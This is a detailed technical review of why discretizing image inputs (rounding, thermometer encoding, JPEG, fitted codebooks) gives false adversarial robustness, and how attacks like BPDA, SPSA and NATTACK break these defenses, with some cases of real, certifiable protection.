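Without adversarial training, the network with plain rounding kept 3.57% accuracy under attack, while the coded networks, which discard the same information, kept more than 50%.

The low figure for rounding is surprising. If PGD had used the true derivative of the rounding step, its gradient would have been zero and it would have done no more damage than random noise. Instead it did almost as much damage as it did to the ordinary network. *Thermometer Encoding* doesn't explain how PGD got a gradient through the rounding. Buckman and colleagues must have used a substitute, most likely treating the rounding step as the identity function or taking the gradient at the rounded image.

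If so, they attacked the rounded network with a method that works well against discretization and the coded networks with LS-PGA, so the table mostly compares two attacks. The separate weights for each bucket could still have helped, but the thermometer network later fell to 0% accuracy at the same budget, which leaves no measurable benefit from them.

### How weak was LS-PGA?

With the published step size, LS-PGA would be little better than random noise on CIFAR-10, by the arithmetic given earlier.

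That arithmetic assumes each step uses only the sign of the gradient. The workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* uses the gradient itself, so the size of a step has no fixed limit. But in practice the steps would probably be even smaller, because the loss depends on thousands of pixels and the gradient for any one pixel is usually far below 1.

The workshop paper's pseudocode adds to the confusion. It updates the logits at every step but computes the next soft code from the previous soft code, so the updated logits never reach the network. An attack implemented as written would not use its own gradients. This must be a misprint, since the formulas in the same appendix do use the updated logits.

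Other results suggest that the real attack was stronger than the reported settings imply. Buckman and colleagues found LS-PGA stronger than discrete gradient ascent in every case, which would be odd if LS-PGA were almost random. The paper also treats the two attacks as equivalent when they take a single step, which is possible only if the logit step is large. One step of discrete gradient ascent moves every pixel to the bucket that looks most harmful, while a logit step of 0.01 changes almost nothing.

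Readers can't tell from the printed descriptions how large the steps were. They would need the code that produced the published figures. The workshop paper also doesn't report a test with purely random changes, which would have shown how much of the drop from 94.22% to 50.50% came from following the gradient.

The evidence that LS-PGA was weak doesn't depend on the step size. Athalye and colleagues trained a thermometer network adversarially, reproduced the accuracy of about 80% under LS-PGA, and then reduced it to 30% with their own attack at the same budget. The reported accuracy was therefore measured correctly, but with a weak attack. In conference slides, Athalye and Carlini (2018) said they had used the original attacks to reproduce the original claims for the defenses they broke, and had shown their results to the defenses' designers.

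One likely weakness of LS-PGA is that it computes the loss on soft codes, although the network normally receives only ones and zeros. A change that raises the loss on soft codes may not raise it on real ones. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the thermometer encoder with a smooth function throughout the attack was many times less effective than running the real encoder forwards and using the smooth function only for gradients. Their smooth function differed from the one in LS-PGA, but the less effective attack also optimized the loss on codes that the network never normally receives.

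The changing temperature also undermines one of the checks that Buckman and colleagues made. On MNIST, the loss levelled off and the gradient vanished after about 40 steps, and they concluded that more steps wouldn't help. But if the temperature falls by a factor of 1.2 at each step, it is about 1,470 times lower after 40 steps. A gap of 1 between two logits then becomes 1,470, and the softmax probability of one bucket rounds to exactly 1 in floating point. The gradient vanishes and the loss stops changing, whether or not the attack has found a good perturbation.

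The weakness of LS-PGA affected training as well as testing. Buckman and colleagues warned that adversarial training tends to overfit to the attack it uses, citing networks that resist FGSM but fail against stronger attacks. They then trained and tested their own networks with LS-PGA. Athalye and colleagues blame this for the network's final accuracy of 30%, well below what Mądry and colleagues had achieved without any encoding. The coded networks also became robust to LS-PGA in fewer training steps than the ordinary network needed for PGD, possibly because their training examples were easier.

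### Can a robustness score avoid the problem?

If weak attacks give misleading results, one alternative is to estimate robustness without attacking the model. CLEVER, a score that Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to do this by measuring how steep the network's output is near an image. Let g be the raw score of the predicted class minus that of another class, L the steepest slope of g within a distance R of the image x₀, and

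score = min(g(x₀)/L, R).

If the predicted class leads by 6 points and the slope of that lead never exceeds 12 points per unit of distance, the other class can't overtake it within a distance of 0.5. Nobody can compute the maximum slope, L, exactly for a large network, so CLEVER measures the gradient at many random points and uses extreme value statistics to estimate L.

Goodfellow showed that a staircase function also defeats CLEVER. His example places h(x) = ceil(cx)/c, which rounds up to the next of c levels, in front of a fragile network. Every random point will almost certainly land on a flat step, so CLEVER measures a slope of zero and gives the network a high robustness score. With c = 255, the function doesn't change 8-bit images at all, so the score improves even though the network gives the same answer as before for every ordinary image file.

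Goodfellow answered the objection that CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps by replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp. If the ramps take up a fifth of the width of each step, the slope for a pixel is zero at 80% of points and 5 at the rest. Narrower ramps can make nonzero slopes arbitrarily rare while keeping the function free of jumps. Rounding errors can have a similar effect on an ordinary network, for instance when a unit saturates and its gradient becomes exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user can't tell a robust model from a failed measurement.

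Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for people who know how their network processes an image. Such a user can treat the rounding as the identity function when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had done. Weng and Zhang's team tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two input transformations, one that kept only the top three bits of each colour channel and one that applied JPEG compression. They used 100 random images and skipped those that the network misclassified. The last column gives the average L2 distance that a Carlini–Wagner attack needed on the same images.

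| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit rounding | JPEG | Carlini–Wagner distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

Rounding now lowered the score by 22% to 28% instead of inflating it. Weng and colleagues concluded that neither transformation made the network more robust, which agrees with the results of adaptive attacks on rounding. The score may have dropped because setting the lower five bits to zero darkens the image and removes detail, which probably makes the network less sure of the correct class to begin with.

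The reply solves the problem for a rounding step the user knows about. Goodfellow had already noted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user found and removed the cause of the missing gradients. Weng and colleagues also argued that computing CLEVER from raw class scores avoids saturation in the softmax, and that sampling many random points should get past small regions with misleading gradients. Neither precaution guarantees that CLEVER will detect an unknown kind of masking.

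The extended score also does not give a lower bound for the rounded network. It measures how steeply the output changes with the rounded image, but an attacker changes the original image, and a tiny change there can cause a large jump after rounding. When only the top three bits remain, a pixel of 95 becomes 64 and a pixel of 96 stays at 96, so raising the pixel from 95 to 96 changes the network's input by 32 levels. An image with many pixels next to such a rounding threshold can therefore be much closer to misclassification than its score indicates.

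## How does backward pass differentiable approximation defeat discretized inputs?

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces the zero gradient of a rounding step with one the attacker can use. The attacker runs the real defense to get the network's output, then computes the gradient as if the defense were a smooth function. Athalye and colleagues used this method to break thermometer encoding and a group of ImageNet defenses that included bit-depth reduction.

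### The straight-through estimator

The basic technique predates the defenses. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) compares four ways to train networks containing units that are either on or off. The derivative of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the threshold, which is the same problem that rounding a pixel creates. One of the four methods, which the paper calls the straight-through estimator, takes the gradient at the unit's output and uses it unchanged as the gradient at its input. The paper credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The estimate is biased, but it has the right sign for a single layer of such units, though not always for several layers in a row.

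*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that some researchers use the same name for an estimator they derive from a probabilistic model of binary units. Here the name always means the simple version, which treats the non-differentiable step as the identity function.

The trick suits rounding because the rounded image Q(x) is close to the original x. If f is the loss as a function of the image that the network receives, the attacker uses

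∇ₓ f(Q(x)) ≈ ∇f(u) at u = Q(x).

In other words, the attacker rounds the image, computes the network's ordinary gradient at the rounded image, and applies that gradient to the unrounded one. This takes one line of code. Deep-learning software has an operator, often called stopgrad, that leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The expression

x + stopgrad(Q(x) − x)

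equals Q(x) exactly, but its derivative with respect to x is 1. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies the same operator to simulations of random reactions. The simulation runs with discrete events, while the gradients come from a Gumbel-softmax version of them. These gradients are biased too, but they worked well for optimization.

### BPDA inside PGD

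The identity function only works as a substitute if the defense's output has the same shape as the image. A thermometer encoder turns one number into 16 bits, so the attacker can't pass the gradient back unchanged. But BPDA allows any differentiable substitute whose output is close to the defense's.

Write E for the real encoder and s for the smooth substitute. Combined with PGD, the attack works as follows:

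1. Start from a random image x within the budget.
2. Compute z = E(x) with the real encoder, run the network on z and compute the loss. Stop if the network misclassifies z.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z in the usual way. This part is exact.
4. Multiply it by the derivative of s at x to get an approximate gradient for the image.
5. Move each pixel one small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and bring it back to the edge of the budget if it has gone too far.
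6. Repeat from step 2.

Take the pixel of 100 again, with 4-bit rounding and a budget of 8/255. The network receives 102. Suppose the gradient at the rounded value is −0.2, so a darker pixel would raise the loss. The true gradient at the original pixel is −0.2 × 0 = 0, and ordinary PGD leaves the pixel alone. With the identity as substitute, the gradient is −0.2 × 1 = −0.2, and PGD lowers the pixel. If each step is 1/255 and the sign of the gradient doesn't change, this happens:

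| Steps taken | Pixel stored by the attacker | Pixel the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 102 |
| 1 | 99 | 102 |
| 6 | 94 | 102 |
| 7 | 93 | 85 |
| 8 | 92 | 85 |

The first six steps don't change the pixel value the network receives, and the seventh lowers it by 17 levels. The attacker has to store the unrounded pixel between steps, because rounding it every time would turn 99 back into 102 and the pixel would never change.

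If the gradient had been positive, PGD would have raised the pixel to 108, and the network would still have received 102. An L∞ budget gives each pixel its own allowance, so this wasted change would not reduce how much PGD could change other pixels.

### Why an inaccurate gradient is good enough

The identity's slope matches the average slope of the staircase, though not its slope at any single point, because each bucket is 17 values wide and each jump is 17 levels high. The identity also never gets the direction of a pixel's change wrong, since darkening a pixel can't raise its rounded value. This is the favourable single-layer case that Bengio and colleagues described.

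The substitute's changes still differ from the real ones in size and timing. Under the substitute, a pixel changes by one level per step, but the value the network receives stays the same for six steps and then jumps by 17 levels. A gradient describes small changes, so it may mispredict the effect of this jump, and some pixels will cross a boundary in a way that lowers the loss. Later steps have to correct this, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack, as Athalye and colleagues found. They ran their attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps, while the original CIFAR-10 tests of thermometer encoding used seven.

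The attacker must use the substitute only in the backward pass. If the identity also replaced rounding in the forward pass, the attack would be plain PGD on an undefended network. After six steps, it would treat the pixel in the table as six levels darker, although the defended network still receives 102. It would also stop as soon as the undefended network made a mistake. Using a substitute in both passes failed completely against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one.

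BPDA needs a substitute that responds to changes in the image roughly as the defense does. If an encoder gave the 16 brightness levels new values in a scrambled order, darkening a pixel would sometimes raise the value the network receives. The gradient computed with the identity as the substitute would then often have the wrong sign, and the attacker would need a different substitute.

Very coarse rounding causes a milder problem. With 1-bit rounding and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, only about 6% of evenly spread pixel values can cross the cutoff, but the identity approximation gives every pixel the same slope. An attacker who wants a small L2 distance then wastes most of it on pixels whose rounded values can't change.

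In the tests by Athalye's team, BPDA's clearest partial failure was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with a similar one from a generative network. BPDA succeeded on only 45% of the images. A failed BPDA attack is weak evidence of robustness, because an attack with a better differentiable approximation might succeed.

### A substitute for thermometer codes

In the notation of Athalye's team, which puts the ones on the left, bit k of a code with l levels is 1 if x > k/l and 0 otherwise. Their smooth substitute for bit k is

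s(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

For a pixel of 0.66 and ten levels, the substitute and the real code are

- (0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Rounding every entry of the first line up to a whole number gives the second line. The published formula rounds down instead, which would give ten zeros. This must be a mistake, but it doesn't affect an attack that uses the real encoder in the forward pass.

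The slope of s(x)ₖ is 1 if x is above k/l and 0 if it is below. (The upper limit of 1 never comes into play.) The approximate gradient for a pixel is therefore the sum of the gradients for all the bits that are currently on:

dL/dx ≈ Σ ∂L/∂zₖ, over all k with k/l < x.

This is a crude guide. At 16 levels, a pixel of 0.9 has 14 bits on, but a budget of 0.031 only lets the attacker switch off the fourteenth, so the sum includes 13 bits that can't change. It also leaves out the next bit to switch on, so it doesn't directly show what brightening the pixel would do. A pixel in the darkest bucket has no bits on, and its gradient is still zero.

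The substitute probably worked because the gradients for most bits tend to have the same sign, so their sum has the correct sign too. This would happen if an ordinarily trained network responds to brightness in roughly the same direction across the range. Adversarial training may make the signs less consistent, since it can cause the network to learn different weights at different boundaries.

### From 50% to 0%, and from 80% to 30%

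These are the results on CIFAR-10, as accuracy in percent. The last row is the network by Mądry and colleagues, which receives ordinary pixels.

| Network | LS-PGA, ε = 0.031 | BPDA, ε = 0.015 | BPDA, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer, ordinary training | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Thermometer, adversarial training | 80 | not given | 30 |
| Adversarial training only | not applicable | not applicable | 47–50 (ordinary gradients) |

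The network without adversarial training fell to near-zero accuracy, and was already down to 1% at half the original perturbation budget. The adversarially trained network kept 30% accuracy, so its training had helped. But it did much worse than an adversarially trained network without the encoder, the baseline that *Thermometer Encoding* had claimed to improve on.

The likely reason is that the network had trained against the weak LS-PGA. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave a name to the gap between the worst case and what a particular attack finds. If L(θ) is the average worst-case loss of a network with weights θ, and L̂(θ, A) is its average loss on examples from attack A, then

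obscurity(θ, A) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, A).

Training against A lowers L̂, either by lowering L or by increasing the obscurity. A strong attack allows the obscurity to increase only a little, but LS-PGA allowed it to increase a lot. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD with useful gradients, so their network learned from examples much closer to the worst case.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the weak training attack, because the two networks differ in both. It does show that the published combination was a poor substitute for ordinary adversarial training.

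### Five input transformations

The same ICLR 2018 conference accepted a paper that included bit-depth reduction among several ways to clean an image before classifying it. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet:

- cropping and rescaling, which averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops;
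- bit-depth reduction to 3 bits per channel;
- JPEG compression at quality 75;
- total variance minimization, which randomly drops half of the pixels and rebuilds a smooth image from the rest;
- image quilting, which rebuilds the image from 5-by-5 patches of clean images, taken from a collection of a million.

They measured perturbations by normalized L2 distance, the L2 length of the change divided by the L2 length of the image. The attacker had the network's weights but didn't know about the transformation, which makes this a static attack.

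The network was a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy on clean images. When images were transformed only at test time, it correctly classified 40–60% of adversarial images with cropping and 30–40% with total variance minimization or quilting. After the network was retrained on transformed images, quilting resisted 80–90% of attacks that reused the old adversarial examples, which had been made against the original network. The final test used new adversarial examples made against the retrained networks by an attacker who still didn't know about the transformation. At a normalized distance of 0.06, cropping, total variance minimization and quilting kept between 31% and 50% accuracy, depending on the attack.

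Guo and colleagues called bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression weak defenses in this last test. They argued that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random, and rounding is non-differentiable but not random. They left attacks designed for their defenses to future work.

Athalye and colleagues attacked bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression using BPDA with the identity function as the substitute. For random cropping, they averaged the gradient over many random crops, a method called expectation over transformation. Because total variance minimization and quilting are random and non-differentiable, Athalye's team combined BPDA with expectation over transformation to attack them. They tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target class. At a normalized distance of 0.01, the smallest Guo's team had considered, the strongest defense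 had kept over 60% accuracy against the original attacks. Against the new attack at the same distance, its accuracy fell to 0%, and every image was classified as its target class.

A normalized distance of 0.01 is very small. Athalye's team give the root-mean-square change per pixel as 0.05 in one place and 0.005 in another. Only 0.005 can be right, because the root-mean-square pixel value of a typical photograph is around 0.5 on the unit scale, and 1% of that is 0.005, or just over 1/255.

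Guo's team replied privately that the defense might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how the quilting worked. That may be true, but it is a narrower claim than the one in their paper, where they aimed for transformations that stay effective when the attacker has information about the defense. The reply also doesn't support rounding as a defense, because it is only about quilting.

### Attacking a copy of the network

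BPDA requires the attacker to know the encoder and the weights. Other attacks can target the same networks without this knowledge, and they are useful for testing because they don't depend on choosing a good substitute for the encoder.

In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller assumed an attacker who can submit images and read the network's raw class scores, but doesn't know the weights or that there is a defense. The attack has four steps:

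1. Make several copies of the images to be attacked, and add random noise of a different strength to each copy.
2. Submit the noisy images to the target network and record its scores.
3. Train an ordinary, differentiable network to reproduce those scores.
4. Run a Carlini–Wagner attack on the new network, check each result against the target, and keep the closest image that fools it.

The noise shows how the target's scores change around each image, so the copy can better learn which directions lower the correct class's score relative to the others. On an undefended MNIST network, the noise roughly halved the average L2 distance of the adversarial examples, from 3.10 to 1.57. A Carlini–Wagner attack with full access to the network averaged 1.25.

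For thermometer encoding, they attacked the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network Athalye's team used. They trained four copies with different amounts of noise and tested 100 images that the target classified correctly. The attack fooled the target on every image, with an average L2 distance of 2.79, and took 69 seconds per image. With one copy, it succeeded on 96–99% of the images, at distances of about 3.5.

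This attack shows that the encoder can't hide the network's behaviour from someone who can read the network's scores. However, the 100% doesn't replace the 30% accuracy found with BPDA, because this attack had no L∞ limit. An L2 distance above 1.74 is impossible within the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, so many of these examples must have exceeded that budget.

Attackers with less information did much worse. Hashemi and colleagues also tried an older method that trains a copy of the network using only its predicted labels. It fooled the thermometer network on 1% of the images at 8/255 and on 69% at 64/255, where people could hardly recognize the pictures. Examples made against four ordinary networks at once succeeded on at most 39%, with an average L2 distance of 7.47. An evaluation that relied on either attack would have made the defense look very strong.

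### Measuring slopes without a gradient

An attacker can also estimate the gradient by changing the image and watching the loss. The obvious way is to change one pixel value at a time, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, and testing each one in both directions takes 6,144 runs of the network for a single gradient. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, changes all the values at once. It draws a list v of random +1s and −1s, and estimates the gradient for pixel j as

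gⱼ = [L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)] / (2δvⱼ).

Each estimate takes two runs of the network. It is very noisy because it attributes the combined effect of all the pixels to each one, so the attacker averages estimates from many random lists before each step.

SPSA can handle rounding because δ isn't infinitely small. For the pixel of 100, δ = 8/255 gives test values of 108 and 92, which round to 102 and 85. The rounded values differ by 17 over a distance of 16, so the measured slope is close to the 1 that BPDA assumes. With δ = 1/255, the test values 101 and 99 both round to 102 and the slope is zero, although pixels nearer a rounding boundary would still give a nonzero slope.

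Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to attack the JPEG defense from Guo's team on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255. The defense had 15% accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from the undefended network, and 0% under SPSA. They didn't test bit-depth reduction, but JPEG compression also relies on rounding, applied to frequency components instead of pixels.

As a check, they ran SPSA, which searches without gradients, on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training, whose gradients are useful. SPSA found almost nothing new, fooling the network on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. It was also slightly weaker overall, leaving 51% accuracy compared with 47% for PGD.

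The thermometer network with adversarial training fails the same kind of check. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacked it by drawing random images within the perturbation budget and moving the centre of their distribution so that their average loss favours the attacker. The method doesn't estimate the gradient of the loss at any single image. Averaging smooths out the jumps caused by discretization, because if a pixel's random values spread over a whole bucket, their average rounded value changes smoothly as the centre moves.

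The table shows the success rates of several attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, as percentages of the images the network had classified correctly. ZOO and QL are earlier attacks that estimate gradients from the network's outputs. The last column is calculated from the clean accuracy and NATTACK's success rate.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ZOO | QL | BPDA | NATTACK | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
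| Adversarial training only | 87.3 | 16.9 | 40.3 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 45 |
| Thermometer only | 92.8 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Thermometer with adversarial training | 88.5 | 0.0 | 42.3 | 76.1 | 91.2 | 8 |

NATTACK improved on BPDA by 15 points against the adversarially trained thermometer network, but by only one point against the network with adversarial training alone, where BPDA amounts to an ordinary gradient attack. The 30% accuracy that Athalye's team measured for the thermometer network was therefore still too high, and the true figure is at most about 8%. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of masked gradients, and here it suggests that BPDA with the crude substitute described above missed many adversarial examples.

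NATTACK needs a lot of computation, up to 600 rounds of 300 images each, but Li and colleagues report that it and BPDA each took about 30 seconds to find an adversarial example on CIFAR-10.

The other columns show that a single black-box attack can be an unreliable test. ZOO never fooled either thermometer network, probably because it measures slopes from tiny changes to individual pixels, which rarely cross a boundary. QL uses random samples much as NATTACK does, but it fooled the adversarially trained thermometer network less than half as often. Li's team then turned QL into NATTACK one change at a time. Moving the projection inside the loss raised the success rate from 42.3% to 54.7%, changing how the samples were generated raised it to 83.3%, and rescaling the losses in each round raised it to 90.9%.

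Chuan Guo, who was first author on the input transformations paper, later helped to break bit-depth reduction with even less information. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) used the boundary attack, which needs only the predicted label. The attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the network misclassifies and moves towards the original in random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. The ordinary version made no progress against 3-bit rounding on ImageNet. The researchers then replaced its pixel-by-pixel noise with smooth waves that brighten or darken whole regions. After 30,000 queries, this version had reduced the average squared change per value to about 0.001, or a typical change of 8/255.

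The attack didn't require knowing which transformation the defender had chosen. Guo, Frank and Weinberger had expected it to work because denoising mostly removes fine detail and leaves broad patterns alone. This explanation fits JPEG compression better than rounding, which treats every pixel separately, so it remains unclear why smooth noise gets past 3-bit rounding so much more easily.

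## When does discretization give real protection?

Discretization gives real protection when the original pixel values lie far from the edges of their buckets. Suppose every value in an image is more than ε from the nearest edge. Then no attack that changes each value by at most ε can move any of them into another bucket, so any network receives the same input as it would without the attack.

The condition is |xⱼ − e| > ε for every pixel value xⱼ and every bucket edge e. It applies to thermometer codes as well as rounding, so an image is provably safe when the boundary count that Coutinho and colleagues use is zero.

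A bucket must be wider than 2ε to contain any safe values. With 4-bit rounding and a budget of 8/255, only the middle value of each interior bucket is safe, and no ordinary photograph consists entirely of such values.

Binary inputs meet the condition for any ε below 0.5. *Quantum Parity Representations* (Kim, Knitter and colleagues, 2026) applies this to classifiers built on parity features. Such a feature is +1 if an even number of selected bits are ones and −1 if the number is odd, so flipping one selected bit reverses it. Without rounding, FGSM could sharply lower the accuracy of these classifiers. With inputs first rounded to 0 or 1, accuracy stayed exactly the same up to ε = 0.3 and dropped sharply at ε = 0.5. FGSM is a weak attack, but no attack with ε below 0.5 can change the rounded input. The paper calls this a property of the interface and doesn't claim that the learned representation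 is robust.

### Why handwritten digits suit rounding

MNIST comes close to meeting the condition. With a cutoff of 0.5 and a budget of 0.3, only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can flip, and few MNIST pixels fall in that range. Coutinho and colleagues found that 81% of the test pixels are exactly 0 and only 2.9% lie within 0.15 of the cutoff.

Adversarial training can produce a network that thresholds its input without being designed to. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. The layer produced three copies of the image, each thresholded at a different value.

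In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that binary data can be much easier to defend than continuous data. They compared two artificial datasets. In one, each pixel is its typical value for the class plus Gaussian noise. In the other, each pixel is −1 or +1 and matches the pattern for its class slightly more often than not. With suitable noise levels, one training example is enough to classify 99% of unperturbed images correctly in either dataset.

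Under an L∞ attack of fixed size, the number of training examples needed for the Gaussian data grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels, whatever the learning method. For the binary data, one example is still enough if the classifier first rounds each pixel to −1 or +1, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1 (0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale). Schmidt and colleagues then added a fixed layer of threshold filters to real networks. The filters greatly reduced the number of training images the networks needed to become robust on MNIST, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

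### The same cutoff under other attacks

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested how far this protection extends. They trained an ordinary network on digits rounded at a cutoff of 0.5 and attacked it with straight-through gradients, numerically estimated gradients, transferred examples, and searches that need only the predicted label. They counted an image as correct only if every attack failed. To make the perturbations smaller, they also moved each changed pixel back to its original value or to the cutoff wherever this left the rounded image unchanged.

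The table gives accuracy in percent. The L0 attacker could change 12 pixels by any amount.

| Network | Clean | L∞, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Rounded to 1 bit | 98.5 | 64 | 3 | 38 |
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 |

Rounding was a strong defense against L∞ attacks. The median change needed to fool the rounded network was 0.34, the same as for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had higher accuracy under attack, 88% compared with 64%, partly because the test used a budget of 0.3, the same as in its training.

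Under L2 attacks, the rounded network did no better than the ordinary one. An L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. Moving a black pixel to the cutoff takes a change of 0.5, which rounding turns into a change of 1. With an L2 limit of 1.5, the attacker can flip nine fully black or white pixels, since √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5, and the change that reaches the network has an L2 length of 3. Grey pixels are closer to the cutoff, so flipping them takes an even smaller change.

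An L0 attacker can push any chosen pixel past the cutoff, so rounding should offer little protection against L0 attacks. The network with rounded inputs still kept 38% accuracy, twice as much as the ordinary one. Schott and colleagues used only two L0 attacks, neither based on gradients, so this difference is weak evidence that rounding helps.

Even within the L∞ budget, a cutoff can erase changes that matter to people. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes digits altered so that people gave them a new label, although rounding at 0.5 made them identical to the originals. The network confidently kept the old label. By the usual measure it was robust to changes of almost 0.5, but it misclassified these images.

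### Can better codes do the same for photographs?

Ordinary rounding uses evenly spaced levels, regardless of where the pixel values lie. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried fitting the levels to the data. In one of their examples, each image is a single pixel with a value near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes into 1, while rounding to 0.6 or 1 keeps them separate.

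Their main method builds a codebook of k values from the training images. It picks the most common pixel value, removes every pixel within distance r of it, and repeats until it has k codes. For colour images, each code is a full RGB colour. At test time, the defense replaces each pixel with the nearest code. They also tried k-medoids, a clustering method that chooses k pixels to minimize the total distance from every pixel to the nearest chosen one.

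#### The separation condition

Chen and colleagues proved that the first method works on an idealized kind of image. Every pixel starts as one of k true codes, which are all equally common and at least Γ apart. Noise then moves the pixel by at most Γ/8, and larger shifts are less likely. With enough training pixels, the method finds codes within a small distance ν of the true ones, provided Γ > 16ν. The defense then assigns every pixel to the right code under any attack with ε ≤ 5ν.

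The numbers fit together exactly. Since ν is less than Γ/16, an attacked pixel is at distance less than

Γ/8 + 5Γ/16 + Γ/16 = Γ/2

from its own code. The terms are the noise, the attack and the error in the code. By the same reasoning, the pixel is more than Γ/2 from any other code. The network still has to tolerate the error ν in the codes, but the attacker can no longer exploit changes up to five times as large.

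For codes at 0 and 1, Γ is 1, so the guarantee can cover budgets up to about 0.31. MNIST's grey pixels violate the noise assumption, but there are few of them. For a budget of 8/255, ν must be at least 1.6 levels on the 0–255 scale, so the codes must be more than 25.6 levels apart. At that spacing, every pixel must be within about three levels of its code. CIFAR-10's training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues found no separate clusters when they plotted samples of them.

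#### Results with fitted codes

They attacked the defenses with BPDA, using a smooth substitute for the choice of the nearest code:

g(x) = Σₜ cₜ·exp(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σₜ exp(−α|x − cₜ|).

This is an average of the codes cₜ that gives the nearest ones the most weight, and it approaches the real defense as α grows.

On MNIST, retraining the ordinary network on images reduced to two pixel levels raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 80.91%, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Fitted codes gave the same accuracy. Schott and colleagues measured a lower accuracy, 64%, for a similar network, probably because they combined more attacks.

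Fashion-MNIST, which has greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, was much harder to defend. At a perturbation budget of only 0.1, accuracy under attack was 41.41% with plain rounding and 51.53% with k-medoids. Fitting the codes to the data therefore helped here, but accuracy on clean images fell from 91.18% to 87.86%.

On CIFAR-10, fitted codes had no consistent advantage. The table shows results for ordinary networks retrained on discretized images and attacked with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. Each row pairs two settings with similar clean accuracy, and each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack, in percent.

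| Plain rounding | Result | Fitted codes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels per channel | 80.38 / 46.44 | 10 colours | 81.60 / 43.40 |
| 8 levels per channel | 92.27 / 28.13 | 100 colours | 92.80 / 23.90 |
| 16 levels per channel | 94.22 / 13.84 | 300 colours | 94.40 / 20.50 |

Fitting a thermometer code to the data can also make a model less robust if it puts the thresholds in the wrong places. Coutinho and colleagues tested a weightless network whose thermometer concentrates its thresholds where each pixel's values are most common. Random noise of 0.1 lowered its accuracy on MNIST from 95.20% to 10.12%. With evenly spaced thresholds and everything else unchanged, the same noise did no harm. The noise flipped an average of 613 of the 4,704 bits with the fitted thresholds and 52 with the evenly spaced ones. They suggest placing thresholds away from the training data as a possible defense,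 but have not tested it.

#### A certificate for each image

The same reasoning can prove an image safe even when some of its pixels can change codes. A perturbation can move a pixel at most ε farther from its nearest code and at most ε closer to another, so the pixel can reach only codes whose distance from its original value is less than the distance to the nearest code plus 2ε. With codes at 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.1, a pixel of 0.45 can change codes, because 0.55 is less than 0.45 + 0.2, but a pixel of 0.3 can't. Chen and colleagues listed every combination of reachable codes for an image and ran the network on each. If all the answers are correct, no attack within the budget can succeed.

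The number of combinations doubles with each pixel that can flip, so they gave up on images with more than about 2²⁵ to 2³⁰ combinations, depending on the budget. The table gives percentages of the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| Budget | Proved safe | Some combination misclassified | Too many combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96.43 | 2.27 | 1.30 |
| 0.15 | 69.01 | 1.81 | 29.18 |
| 0.20 | 24.96 | 0.66 | 74.38 |
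| 0.30 | 4.31 | 0.02 | 95.67 |

At a budget of 0.1, the protection is proven, and the certified accuracy was higher than 94.18%, the best earlier figure that Chen and colleagues cite. At 0.3, the proof guarantees only 4.31% accuracy, although an adversarially trained network with the same codes kept 97.24% under the BPDA attack.

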